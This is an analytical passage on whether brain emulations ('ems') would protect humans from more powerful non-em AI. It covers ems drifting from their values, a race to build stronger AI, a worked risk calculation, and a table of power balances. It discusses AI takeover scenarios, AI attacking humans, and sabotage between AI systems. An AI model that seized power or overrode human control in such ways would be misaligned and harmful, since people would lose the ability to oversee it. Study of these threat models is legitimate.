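By the time non-em AI overtook ems, many ems might have gradually lost the attachments that were supposed to make them protect humans. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarises his view that digital minds may increasingly outsource parts of their thinking, which would make them less distinct as individuals. Minds without pleasure, or even without consciousness, could also replace minds that had them if they earned more.

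Ems would also have reasons to build AI stronger than themselves. An em firm that used better AI could outbid its rivals, even if all the firms would be safer without it. Ems that run faster than human brains might do this research within weeks of calendar time, leaving humans little chance to object. Ems would then be in the position humans had been in, depending on property that stronger minds could take.

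Starting with ems therefore means going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of disaster if non-em AI arrives without ems, and a 10% chance that ems themselves cause a disaster first. To make humans safer overall, ems would have to reduce the risk from non-em AI to below about 22%. They might do so by inspecting the new systems or slowing their development. They would also have a strong motive to try, because many of them would expect to be alive when those systems arrived.

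| Balance of power | What ems change before an attack | What ems change after one |
|---|---|---|
| Ems are the strongest party | Non-em AI has little chance of winning, so ems can deter it until something stronger replaces them. | Ems would probably win, so humans would depend mainly on the ems' own restraint. |
| Ems and non-em AI are about equally strong | United ems could make an attack too risky. Divided ems might change little, and fear of their growth could cause an earlier attack. | If ems keep even a small share of power, they could pay to spare humans and the Earth. |
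| Non-em AI is far stronger than ems and humans together | Ems change very little, unless the AI still needs their work or can't protect itself from their sabotage. | Ems are as helpless as humans, and scanning gives the AI a way to preserve people without their bodies or the Earth. |
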